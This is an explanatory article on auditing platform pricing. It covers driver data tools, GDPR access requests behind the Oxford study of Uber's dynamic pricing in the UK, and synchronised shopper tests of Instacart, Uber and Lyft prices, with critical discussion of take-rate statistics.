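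Different definitions probably do not explain every disagreement. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School studied about 50,000 trips by three veteran US drivers and found that Uber's average take rate had passed 50% in many cities. Consumer Watchdog, a US consumer group, reports that the rate for one of the three, in Texas, rose from 15% in Uber's early years to more than 50% in 2026. According to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, Sherman also found that the gap between fares and driver pay grew sharply after the 2022 switch to upfront pricing. Uber called the findings on take rates "wildly and historically misleading", according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*.

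Sherman's data covers fifty thousand rides but only three drivers, so it can show convincingly what happened to those three over a decade, but very little about the average driver. FairFare had 15 times as many drivers in Colorado alone and found the take rate falling after 2022, when Sherman found it rising. In the UK, the take rate rose from about 25% to 29% after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, according to the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025).

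FairFare's trend may differ for at least two reasons. One is that the drivers in the sample changed over the years. FairFare began collecting data in 2023, so its records for 2017 come only from people who still had an Uber account six years later. The other is that FairFare depends on whatever Argyle lists as platform fees. In the Colorado averages, fees, pay and tips add up to nearly the whole price, so the fees probably included insurance for most of the period. If Uber began to record insurance separately in 2023 or 2024, FairFare would show a falling take rate even if drivers' share of the fare had not changed. This is a guess, but comparing fares directly with drivers' pay for each year would test it.

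Uber could settle the question, since it has the records of every ride. It used to publish a global take rate for its ride business every quarter, but NELP notes that the company stopped at the start of 2025.

### Relying on Argyle

FairFare's Colorado results cover only Uber because Argyle did not provide the price passengers paid for Lyft trips when the researchers built the tool. The researchers worried that this was unfair to Uber. A company that faces scrutiny when its competitor does not has a reason to restrict its data, or to lobby for a law that requires all companies to disclose theirs.

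Argyle could also lose its access to Uber, change its prices or drop the data field with passengers' fares, and FairFare could not prevent it. The researchers planned to develop their own way to collect the data. Drivers in Colorado have had another way to see fares since February 2025, when the state began to require platforms to show them, after each trip, what the passenger paid.

The connection to a driver's account can fail even when nobody cuts it off, as the team found in Washington State. Drivers there can claim lost pay if a platform wrongly deactivates them. The claim is usually their average daily earnings over the 12 weeks before deactivation, multiplied by the number of days they were locked out, plus 12% interest. A driver who earned $8,400 in those 84 days averaged $100 a day, so they could claim $3,000 before interest for 30 days without access.

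Staff at the state's largest drivers' union had been preparing these claims by photographing earnings screens on drivers' phones and typing the numbers into spreadsheets. FareShare, which the researchers built on top of FairFare, collects the records through Argyle and generates the report. Rao and colleagues found that FareShare cut the time to prepare a report from two or three hours to about two minutes. It could also use Lyft accounts, because a claim for lost pay does not require the passenger's price.

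Of the 178 accounts that drivers linked in the first three months, 35 delivered no data. Most of these were Uber accounts, and the usual cause was an error at Argyle that neither the researchers nor the union could fix. After repeated failures, the union's lawyers sometimes stopped using the tool for a case, and staff kept taking screenshots as additional evidence. Uber's security system also emailed a driver in Seattle, who had just linked an account with the union's help, a warning about a sign-in from Chicago. The driver feared being locked out of the app.

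When the connection worked, the records were useful for more than lost pay. In one case, the company omitted a trip in Vancouver, Washington, from its account of events, and the lawyers used the coordinates in the driver's data to show that the trip had taken place.

FareShare also changed who could see drivers' data. In Colorado the union saw only aggregates, but a lawyer preparing a claim needs the trip records of a named driver. Drivers had to press a separate button to share their data with the union, and several missed it. Organisers wanted sharing to be the default, with union staff explaining the terms, since drivers would blame the union if anything went wrong, but the researchers' ethics rules required explicit consent. I don't think there is an easy answer, because a driver who has just lost their income may agree to almost anything a helpful representative suggests.

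### Larger pools of driver records

FairFare spread beyond Colorado after a media campaign and contacts with other unions. By November 2024, 440 drivers in other states had contributed data on 758,409 rides, with an average take rate of 28%. Their take rates also peaked in 2021–22 and then fell, so the Colorado trend is less likely to have been specific to that state, though any problem with Argyle's fee data would affect both groups. Schwarz reports that by December 2025 the tool had collected data on four million rides from more than a thousand accounts.

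The project may have ended since then. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an outside directory of such tools, marked FairFare as "put to rest" in an entry last modified in July 2026.

Gridwise sells analysis of data pooled from drivers who use its app to track their work. Unlike FairFare, it has figures for Lyft. In the second quarter of 2026, Lyft's average price was $19.83 and its platform fee was $3.11, or about 16%. Uber's fee per trip had risen 14% in a year, while its price had risen 8.8%. Gridwise attributes the increase in fees partly to more premium rides and partly to cheaper insurance. If cheaper insurance did contribute, Uber kept at least some of the savings, which weakens its case for leaving insurance costs out of its share of the fare.

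Drivers' gross pay per trip also rose, by 7.6% to a record $15.78. In 2025 as a whole, fares had risen 9.6%, also faster than drivers' earnings, according to *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (Shibu, 2026).

Gridwise markets these numbers to investors. It advertises that forecasts of Uber's gross profit using its data had a median error of 0.97% over the past four quarters, compared with 1.30% for Wall Street's consensus. This is a sales claim, but anyone can compare the forecasts with the gross profit Uber publishes, a check that FairFare never had. Enough pooled driver records can apparently track a company's finances quite closely.

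The investors who buy the analysis may want Uber's share of the fare to rise. A driver data cooperative tries to avoid this conflict of interest by giving drivers ownership of the pooled records, so they decide who may use the data and split any income from it. Driver's Seat, in the US, was set up this way. Driver ownership would not have solved FairFare's technical problem, though, because a cooperative that collects records through linked accounts still needs the platform to leave the connection open.

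## Pay records obtained through data protection law

Data protection law in the UK and the EU requires Uber to give drivers their records, so drivers don't have to depend on a connection that the company or a middleman may close. The first drivers to try this were four in the UK. For almost a year, they repeatedly asked Uber for their GPS records and the total time they had spent on the platform, so they could work out their hourly pay and what they were owed. They had "little success", according to Responsible Data's *Data Protection Stories*, and in March 2019 they sued. One of them, James Farrar, founded Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that files access requests for gig workers.

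The organisation's files later made a much larger audit possible. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines 258 UK Uber drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 to find out what changed when Uber introduced dynamic pricing. The rollout began in London in February 2023 and covered the whole country by that summer.

### What a worker can ask for

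The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Article 15 gives people a right of access, so they can ask an organisation for a copy of their data and an explanation of where it came from, what the organisation uses it for and who receives it. For some automated decisions, the organisation must also give meaningful information about the logic involved. It normally has one month to reply to an access request and cannot charge for an ordinary one.

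Article 20, the right to data portability, entitles people to a machine-readable file they can take to another service, but it covers only data they provided themselves, under a contract or by consent. Regulators count a driver's GPS trail as data the driver provided, but not a fraud score the company calculates from it. The driver would have to ask for the score under Article 15.

Access requests can reveal data that the app does not display. When Uber introduced dynamic pricing in the UK, it removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. But the fares were still in the files Uber sent in reply to access requests.

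### From one driver's files to a pooled dataset

Each driver signs a document letting Worker Info Exchange make requests and receive replies on their behalf. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the organisation as saying it had processed more than 500 requests in eight months, for workers at seven platforms including Amazon Flex, Deliveroo and Uber.

Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its internal systems. The researchers spent days at a time in the organisation's office working out what the fields meant. They compared Uber's guide to the data with drivers' weekly earnings reports, and asked drivers and organisers whether their interpretation made sense. They then built a tool that cleaned and joined the tables so that staff without technical skills could use them.

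The files held up to nearly a decade of a person's movements and earnings. The tool ran on a single office laptop that only a senior member of staff could use. For the audit, the researchers took copies with names and email addresses removed and each driver's Uber ID replaced by a code. Worker Info Exchange could trace a code back to a driver, but the researchers could not.

A few months after dynamic pricing began, a researcher and an organiser showed 15 drivers some simple charts of the data and asked what they wanted to know. The drivers' answers determined much of what the researchers went on to study. They liked a chart that compared pay per hour with and without waiting time, and called the line that included waiting "the real line". Several suspected that Uber was taking more than the 25% it claimed. One driver who got £32 for a trip had asked the passenger, who had paid £64. Others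 thought Uber had recruited so many new drivers that everyone was waiting longer, or feared that the app would send them fewer jobs if they turned one down. The researchers added measures of waiting time and of how many offers each driver accepted.

### Matching fares to payments

Uber's files listed trips in one table and payments in another, with no trip identifier to connect them, so the researchers matched trips to payments by time. If a trip ended at 14:32 and a payment appeared at the same moment, they treated it as the pay for that trip. They could not do this for costs that Uber repaid to drivers, such as London's congestion charge, because the times did not match.

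The meaning of the "original fare" column also changed in February 2022. Until then it gave the passenger's price, which the researchers confirmed with individual drivers, and the payments table listed Uber's commission separately. The commission was always 20% of the fare in the early years and 25% later. After the change, the commission entries disappeared and the "original fare" no longer seemed to match what the passenger had paid. At the time, Uber was changing its contracts to comply with a Supreme Court ruling on drivers' employment status, so that passengers paid Uber instead of the driver. The fares reappeared in February 2023, when dynamic pricing began.

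There are therefore no take rates for the year before dynamic pricing. The comparison is between the period up to early 2022 and the period from early 2023, and Uber changed both its contracts and its pricing in between. As Binns and colleagues note, access requests have the advantage that the data come straight from the company and not through an intermediary such as Argyle. But the company can still change what a column means without telling anyone. The researchers noticed this change because the old commission was a fixed percentage they could check. They would have had more trouble spotting it under dynamic pricing.

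### Hourly pay and waiting time

Uber and Deliveroo both prefer to leave waiting out of working time. In Uber's case, an employment tribunal decided that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available for a trip, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2021. Uber still pays only for the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. From 2020 to 2024, drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition of working time and £15.98 by the tribunal's. Both figures are before drivers' costs for fuel, insurance and maintenance.

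Pay fell on both definitions after dynamic pricing began, but by very different amounts. These figures are adjusted for inflation:

| Average hourly pay | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of their available time that drivers spent on jobs, which fell from 60% to 53%. If that share had stayed at 60%, pay for all available time would have dropped only to about £21.50. So around four-fifths of the fall came from longer waits, and the rest from lower pay while on a job. Binns and colleagues also found that in most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for the next job than carrying passengers.

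This makes it harder to attribute the whole loss to the pricing algorithm. Dynamic pricing could have lengthened waits by deterring passengers with higher fares. But recruiting thousands of drivers would also have lengthened waits, even at the old prices, and several drivers at the workshop thought Uber was doing this.

The average for all drivers can also shift because different people are driving, so the researchers looked separately at 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after it. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, and 93 of the 114 were worse off. The paper describes this as a larger drop than the one for all drivers, although it was 8%, compared with 14% for all drivers. The most likely explanation is that the figures for the 114 are not adjusted for inflation, which was high at the time. In that case, some of the 21 drivers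 who seemed to gain probably lost in real terms too.

Binns and colleagues also report that dynamic pricing made drivers' pay less equal. They split the 114 drivers into those whose pay rose and those whose pay fell, and found that the two groups earned similar amounts before the change but diverged after it. This is weak evidence, because groups defined by whether their pay later rose or fell are bound to diverge. Comparing the spread of pay across all 114 drivers in each year would have been a better test. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in hours worked or years of experience. The drivers whose pay rose accepted slightly more of the jobs Uber offered them, and Uber's share of their fares was more often close to the old 25%.

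### How Uber's cut could stay at 25% and still grow

Before dynamic pricing, Uber took 25% of every fare. Afterwards it took more than half of some fares and lost money on other trips by paying the driver more than the passenger paid. Its mean share was still 25%, but the median rose to 29%. For example, if Uber's shares of five fares were −10%, 25%, 29%, 36% and 45%, the mean would be 25% and the median 29%, because the loss on the first trip would pull the mean down. Only 46% of drivers kept an average of at least 75% of their fares.

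When the press reported that Uber's cut was as high as 47%, an Uber spokesman said that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the take rate had "remained stable for many years". Binns and colleagues accept that the unchanged mean supports this. But, as with the Colorado rides, the average rate per trip can differ from Uber's overall share of the money.

If Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, its trip-weighted take rate, in which every trip counts equally, is 25%. Its money-weighted take rate, in which every pound counts equally, is £13 out of £40, or 32.5%. The two are related as follows:

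Money-weighted rate = trip-weighted rate + (covariance of fare and rate ÷ average fare)

The covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. In the example, each fare is £10 above or below the average of £20, and its rate is 15 percentage points above or below the average of 25%, in the same direction as the fare. The covariance is £10 × 0.15 = £1.50, and dividing it by £20 gives the missing 7.5 percentage points. Under a fixed commission, the covariance is zero and the two rates are equal, so nobody had to distinguish them before 2023.

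Uber took a larger percentage of expensive fares. The University of Oxford quotes Binns as saying that "the higher the value of the trip, the more of a cut Uber takes", and that drivers earn less per minute when the customer pays more. The evidence doesn't establish the second claim. The paper's chart groups trips by Uber's share and gives the average fare and driver's pay per minute for each group. Trips with a high Uber share tend to have high fares and low pay whatever the algorithm does. For example, four trips of equal length could combine a fare of £12 or £20 with pay of £10 or £12 in every possible way. Uber's share would be highest, at 50%, when the fare is £20 and the pay £10, and lowest, at zero, when both are £12. A chart sorted by share would show pay falling as fares rise, although pay is unrelated to the fare in these four trips.

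The paper does not give a money-weighted rate, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. After dynamic pricing began, Uber's surplus (passengers' fares minus drivers' pay, before Uber's other costs) averaged £11.70 for each hour a driver was on a job. Drivers were earning about £36 an hour on jobs at the time, so Uber kept about 25% of a total of roughly £48. The two figures cover slightly different periods, and drivers' pay may include money that did not come from fares, so the true rate could well be a few points higher. But it was probably much closer to 25% than to the 32.5% in the example.

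The surplus had been £8.47 an hour between January 2020 and February 2022, so it rose by 38%. Binns and colleagues attribute the rise to Uber's larger share of expensive fares. Some of the rise must be inflation, because they adjust hourly pay for inflation but don't mention adjusting the surplus. UK consumer prices rose by roughly a fifth between the two periods, which would reduce the real increase to about 15%. The earlier period also includes the pandemic.

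Uber also calculates its weekly take rate differently. It subtracts passengers' discounts and third-party fees from its share, and the researchers do not. They treat the full fare as Uber's real valuation of the trip, since Uber chose to offer the discount. If a passenger gets £5 off a £20 fare and the driver gets £15, the study puts Uber's share at 25%, even though Uber kept nothing. This is a reasonable way to compare a driver's pay with the price Uber set for the job, but it overstates how much money Uber made.

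Uber rejected the study when it came out, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The company had started showing UK drivers a weekly average take rate a few months earlier. It does not show the rate for each trip, so drivers cannot use the average to check whether Uber takes a larger share of expensive fares.

### Whether drivers could still predict their pay

Drivers at the workshop complained that they no longer knew how much a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year from more than 60 variables, including distance, duration and time of day. They scored the predictions by R-squared, which is 1 when predictions are perfect, 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average, and negative when they are worse than that.

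A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 on trips in 2022, but one trained on 2022 data scored −54 on trips in 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing had made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful.

The researchers' results are more mixed than that. Data from 2019 predicted pay in 2024 with a score of 0.83, and data from 2017 did equally well, so some of what drivers had learned years before the change apparently still held after it. The worst failures involve 2022 and 2023, when Uber was also changing what it recorded. A score of −54 means the predictions were far off, which could easily happen if the meaning of one of the 60 variables had changed, as the fare column's did. When the researchers pooled all the data up to a given year, the models failed on 2023 and 2024 in most cases, so the finding may be partly right. To confirm it, they would need to repeat the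 test with only the variables that Uber recorded the same way throughout.

Pay still followed a pattern under dynamic pricing. Models trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, as high as for any earlier pair of years. A driver could in principle learn the new pattern, but would have to do so from a few thousand of their own trips, without a statistical model.

### What the study can say about the cause

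Binns and colleagues state that their design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed at around the same time, and drivers may have changed how they worked. Comparing cities that switched early with cities that switched late would have helped, but Uber never published the dates. The variation in Uber's share from trip to trip, however, follows directly from the new pricing, since Uber took the same rate from every trip under the old system.

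The 258 drivers had all signed up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices, and may have had more trouble with the company than most drivers. The researchers describe them as slightly younger than the wider workforce, but 58% were under 40, compared with 32% of all private hire drivers in London. The gap with Uber's own drivers may be smaller, since a 2019 study co-authored by an Uber employee put the share under 40 at 52%.

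There is little better evidence to compare the study with. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, calls it the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the UK. Uber could run the same analysis on all of its about 100,000 UK drivers.

### Credit scores and tools for other groups

Most earlier research with access requests used them on a small scale, for example to examine how Apple handles data from its voice assistant, Siri. The main exception was OpenSCHUFA, which the campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation launched in Germany in 2018. They asked people to request their files from SCHUFA, the credit bureau whose scores German landlords and lenders routinely check, and to donate copies. The groups wanted to find out whether the scoring algorithm was biased.

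Hestia Labs, a Swiss company, provides tools that help groups, including Uber drivers, make access requests together. Binns and colleagues cite both projects as inspirations. They warn other researchers not to attempt a mass request lightly. Getting Uber to reply often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers, and someone then had to manage a large store of sensitive records. Worker Info Exchange had spent years doing this before the audit began.

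### Grounds for refusing a request

Some drivers have had to go to court for a fuller answer. Six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information on how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and explain some of their automated decisions (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

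The UK has since changed the right. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation has to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search for a person's data, and the time limit is paused while it waits for details it reasonably needs to deal with the request. These changes largely wrote existing practice into law. They should make little difference to trip records, which Uber keeps in databases it can search by driver, but they may help a company avoid searching years of emails about a deactivation.

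Article 12(5) of the GDPR already lets organisations refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, that a request could also count as excessive if the person abuses the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A driver who asks for trip records to calculate unpaid wages arguably has such a purpose.

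René Mahieu, who researches the right of access, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025) that the wording can be read in two ways. It might only forbid abusive requests, which companies can already refuse, or it might treat any purpose other than data protection as abuse. The second reading would reverse current law, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that people need no particular reason for wanting their data. Mahieu also thinks the rule would be unworkable, since anyone could say they were concerned about data protection. An individual driver could say this, but Worker Info Exchange could hardly do so, because drivers authorise it to make requests for advocacy and research.

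The proposal's explanatory text would also make audits harder, because it describes "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive. People would have to specify what they want, which the Oxford researchers could not have done in advance. They found out what Uber held by asking for everything and then spent months connecting the tables. Mahieu points out that explanatory text cannot by itself restrict a right, but a company could still cite it when refusing a request.

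BDA (2026), the confederation of German employers, supports letting companies refuse requests made for other purposes, and wants the law to define when a request is excessive so that companies have legal certainty. Some requests are abusive. In one German case, a man living in Austria signed up for an optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later. According to Agence Europe, the optician said the man was known for doing this systematically and then claiming compensation when companies refused. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) that a company may refuse a request made solely to claim compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR.

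That ruling came in March 2026 under the existing law, which weakens the case for changing that law. The ruling also seems unlikely to affect most drivers, because they want the records to find out what they earned and were working for Uber long before they asked for them.

It is unclear how much the amendment would help companies. According to Mondaq, they would still have to show that a request was excessive, but only to a "reasonable level", a lower standard than today's. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that workers would have found it harder to get the same results, because the workers might have had to make narrower requests or challenge a refusal before seeing any data. This is a prediction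 by critics of the proposal, and judges could read the new wording more narrowly. Even so, workers may well give up if they have to go to court to find out whether a refusal was lawful.

None of this is law yet. EU leaders had wanted agreement by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026), but the member states settled their position only on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They too would make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, though according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council's announcement does not make clear how far this would go. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to agree its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides can begin negotiating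 the final text.

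## Customers checking prices at the same moment

A synchronised test holds the product, place and time fixed, unlike the Oxford study, in which the Uber trips all had different routes, hours and passengers. If shoppers in such a test see different prices for the same box of cereal in one store, those three factors cannot explain the difference, so the company must be sorting its customers somehow. This reasoning is strong for groceries, whose prices rarely change within the hour, and weaker for rides, whose prices can change within seconds.

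### Filling the same basket on a video call

Instacart is a US app for ordering groceries from supermarkets. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments for retailers. It told retailers on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". Three organisations tested the app in September 2025: Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products; More Perfect Union, a non-profit news outlet; and Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, which published the results.

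The researchers ran five tests of prices at three Safeway and two Target stores. In four of them, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, opened Instacart and entered the address of one store. The researchers then helped them find 18 to 20 specified items. Volunteers took screenshots of the prices, bought nothing and filled in a survey about themselves. The fifth test took place in a conference room in Washington, D.C., so that everyone was in the same location, and its results looked just like those of the other four.

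The researchers could use prices from only 193 of the 437 people who sent them in. Many of the rest had missed an item, picked the wrong size or chosen the wrong store. A mistake the researchers didn't catch would look like a price difference, but it would not explain why, in all five tests, several shoppers had exactly the same prices for every item.

About 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Among items with several prices, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Across all items, including those with a single price, the average gap was about 10%. The tests may have missed some prices, because with about 39 shoppers in a test, a price that Instacart shows to one customer in 50 would go unseen almost half the time.

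The gaps were smaller for whole baskets, because a shopper who paid more for one item often paid less for another:

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
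| Safeway, Washington, D.C. (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

Groundwork Collaborative reports an average gap of about 7%. The totals it lists average just over 6%, though it may not have listed every one.

### Random groups or personal profiles

At the Saint Paul store, nearly every shopper fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices on every item. Software could form such groups at random, as in a drug trial, or from data about each shopper. Some trait should go with higher prices if the groups are based on that data, but not if they are random.

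The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart, first one at a time and then in regressions, which estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. They found only small differences, which could easily have arisen by chance. Random price tests would produce this result, and Instacart says it assigned customers at random.

There is less evidence on past use than on the other traits, because the researchers did not ask about shopping history in the Safeway tests. The samples were also small. If totals at one store typically vary by $3 around the average, a comparison of 20 shoppers with another 20 has a margin of error of about $1.90, so it could easily miss a $1 surcharge on one group. A company can also use information that no survey covers. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) points out that patents held by Instacart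 and Eversight describe grouping customers by income, household size and purchase history. Instacart told Gardner and Gedye that the patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality".

Random testing is still the more likely explanation. Instacart advertised this service to retailers, and it would produce the pattern in the baskets without using personal data.

Every shopper at the Seattle Safeway could buy a box of saltine crackers for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, depending on the shopper. Instacart acknowledged that food brands that advertise on its platform may use data on customers' behaviour to choose discounts.

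### Where the $1,200 comes from

The study's most widely repeated figure is that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. Groundwork Collaborative started from Instacart's estimate that groceries cost $363 per person per month, or $17,424 a year for four people, and took seven per cent of that, which is $1,220.

This is the difference between a household that always gets the highest basket price and one that always gets the lowest, if both buy all their groceries through Instacart. Most households would be somewhere in between. In North Canton, about 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals and 13% saw the highest, so the average basket cost about 2% more than the cheapest, or roughly $340 more over a year.

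Households' gains and losses would also even out if Instacart moved people between groups. If it reassigned every household each week, and basket totals varied by 2.5% around the average, about two-thirds of households would end the year having paid within $60 of the average. The tests could have cost shoppers nothing overall. That depends on what the stores would have charged everyone without the tests, which nobody outside the companies knows.

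Instacart called the figure "completely wrong" and objected that the researchers had extrapolated from short tests of a single, atypical basket to a whole year. The volunteers in fact filled baskets at five stores, but the company is right that the study doesn't show anyone paying the highest price all year.

Instacart also said that most customers saw the standard price, while the researchers stressed that 92% of shoppers in Seattle saw a basket total above the lowest one. Both can be true if the standard price is not the lowest. At the Seattle store, 62% of shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins priced at $4.89, the highest price anyone saw for it. According to a letter from House Oversight Democrats, the Seattle test had 39 baskets, so the 8% who saw the lowest total were about three people.

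### The end of Instacart's tests

On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the study came out, Instacart ended all tests of item prices on its platform. It said the tests had never used personal data but had fallen short of some customers' expectations. Retailers had been able to run them since 2023, and Instacart would not say how many customers they had affected, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

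Target was an exception to Instacart's statement that retailers controlled the prices on its platform. Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart, and Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge. Instacart had therefore run the Target tests itself.

Instacart now promises that two families shopping for the same items at the same store and time will see the same prices. Anyone with a few dozen volunteers can check this by repeating the September test. The promise does not cover discounts. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that retailers and brands may still test different promotions on different customers, so a company could show everyone the same shelf price and still charge them different amounts.

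### The same ride on 55 phones

Consumer Reports next tested Uber and Lyft in March and April 2026. In its *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked prices on more than 40 routes in 18 states. The main results come from 30 of these routes, 15 for each company, which volunteers looked up remotely without booking a ride. Each of three sessions had between 33 and 65 participants, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). Participants differed in whether they shared their location with the app and whether they belonged to Uber's paid membership scheme.

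For one 18-mile Lyft ride across Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different prices. About half saw roughly $40, seven saw less than $31, and six saw about $50, $55 or $65. Counting prices can exaggerate the variation, since some may differ by only a cent or two. On a New York route, for example, 17 riders saw prices between $47.94 and $47.96. Consumer Reports therefore also grouped similar prices and measured the gap between the lowest and highest groups. The median gap across the 30 routes was 42.4%. On several routes it was more than 100%, Consumer Reports (2026) told the Federal Trade Commission in a letter asking for an investigation.

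### Why the gap fell from 50% to 42%

When Consumer Reports announced the study in June, it gave the median gap as approximately 50%, and early news coverage repeated this. The exact figure was 49.8%. On 25 June, Uber wrote that it had used the study's anonymised data to identify the volunteers, and had found three mistakes in their entries. One volunteer had set the app to Uber Reserve, which is for rides booked in advance and usually costs more. Consumer Reports removed the five prices this person had collected, and the median fell to 42.4%. It also removed the prices of two people who had entered a wrong address.

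One person's mistake changed the headline figure by more than seven percentage points because the gap depends only on the highest and lowest prices. If 45 of 55 riders see $40, one price of $30 and one of $60 are enough to make the gap 100%. Adding more volunteers can widen the gap but not narrow it. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that over 80% of the original fares in the data it received were within 5% of the median for their route. This is compatible with a gap of 42%, particularly as Uber's figure leaves out discounts.

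Discounts account for much of the spread on the two routes for which Consumer Reports describes prices from a single minute:

| Route | Before discounts | Gap | After discounts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Phoenix, 18 riders | About $55 to $60 | 9% | $41.21 to $56.96 | 38% |
| Lyft, Atlanta, 37 riders | $12.92 to $14.99 | 16% | $2.28 to $14.99 | 557% |

Both companies admit that they use personal data to decide who gets a promotion, and Consumer Reports does not dispute their claim that they set base fares without it. The two sides therefore agree that customers can pay different amounts because of their personal data, but disagree about what causes the smaller differences in the base fare.

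Consumer Reports and Uber also disagree about whether the discounts are real. Consumer Reports judged 12.4% of them to be fake because the reduced price was still above the median undiscounted price for the route. Uber replied that if the median is $10 and one rider's fare is $12, a $1 promotion still saves that rider $1. That objection is fair, but it fits some cases badly. One rider in Florida saw $82.08 crossed out and replaced by $65.95, while about 40 others saw almost exactly $65.95 with no discount. Uber says the crossed-out price, which appeared with the words "Fares lower than usual", was a comparison with past fares and not a discount, but few customers would notice the difference.

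In Portland, Oregon, volunteers paid for their rides and compared receipts with their drivers, who belonged to a local union. They found that the companies kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. As in Uber's dispute with NELP, the result depends partly on counting insurance in the company's share. Uber also objected that riders and drivers had started out a few feet apart. Drivers earn more when they travel further to a pickup, so the short distance reduced their pay and made Uber's share look larger. The objection is reasonable, but the effect may be small, because the Workers' Algorithm Observatory analysed other Oregon trips for Consumer Reports and found similar averages, 44% for Uber and 52% for Lyft.

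### Whether it was the same ride

Uber's main argument is that two people who request the same route a few seconds apart are requesting different trips, because drivers, traffic and demand have changed in the meantime. Most of the volunteers' requests for a route fell within six minutes of one another. Even requests with the same recorded minute may have been further apart, because the recorded time is when the screenshot was taken. Uber holds a fare for a while so that the customer can decide, so someone who requested a price at 5:45 and someone who requested one at 5:47 could both take their screenshots at 5:47.

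Lyft argues that the test itself changed the prices, which is called an observer effect. Patil (2026) writes in *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing* that when several people check one route at the same moment, Lyft's algorithm treats this as a surge in demand and changes the price. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who has audited both companies' pricing, doubted that a few dozen people could affect prices so dramatically in a large city outside rush hour. But the algorithm responds to demand near the pickup point, and 37 requests from one address within a minute may count as high demand even in Atlanta.

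Many volunteers saw exactly the same price, which some experts thought refuted both arguments. The matching prices do show that a fare isn't unique to each request, but a sudden price change would also produce them. Suppose the Atlanta fare rose from $12.92 to $14.99 at 8:26:20. Everyone who checked before then would see the first price, and everyone else would see the second. The volunteers' prices did fall into two main groups, at about these amounts.

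A single price change would explain the two groups if all the $12.92 requests came first, but not if requests from the two groups alternated second by second. The screenshots record only the minute, but Lyft presumably has the exact times, just as Uber had detailed enough records to find one volunteer's wrong address.

Neither argument explains why promotions differ from one account to another, and neither company claims that it does.

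A smaller test supports the companies on base fares. CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms?* describes eight people who sat side by side in Los Angeles and priced five rides on their phones. Their fares often differed by only a couple of cents. Eight people are too few to detect a price that only one customer in 20 sees, but the result suggests that large differences in the base fare are uncommon among people in the same place at the same time. In the Portland test, ten volunteers saw eight different prices for the same airport trip, though a few of them had discounts.

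### Adding identical accounts to the test

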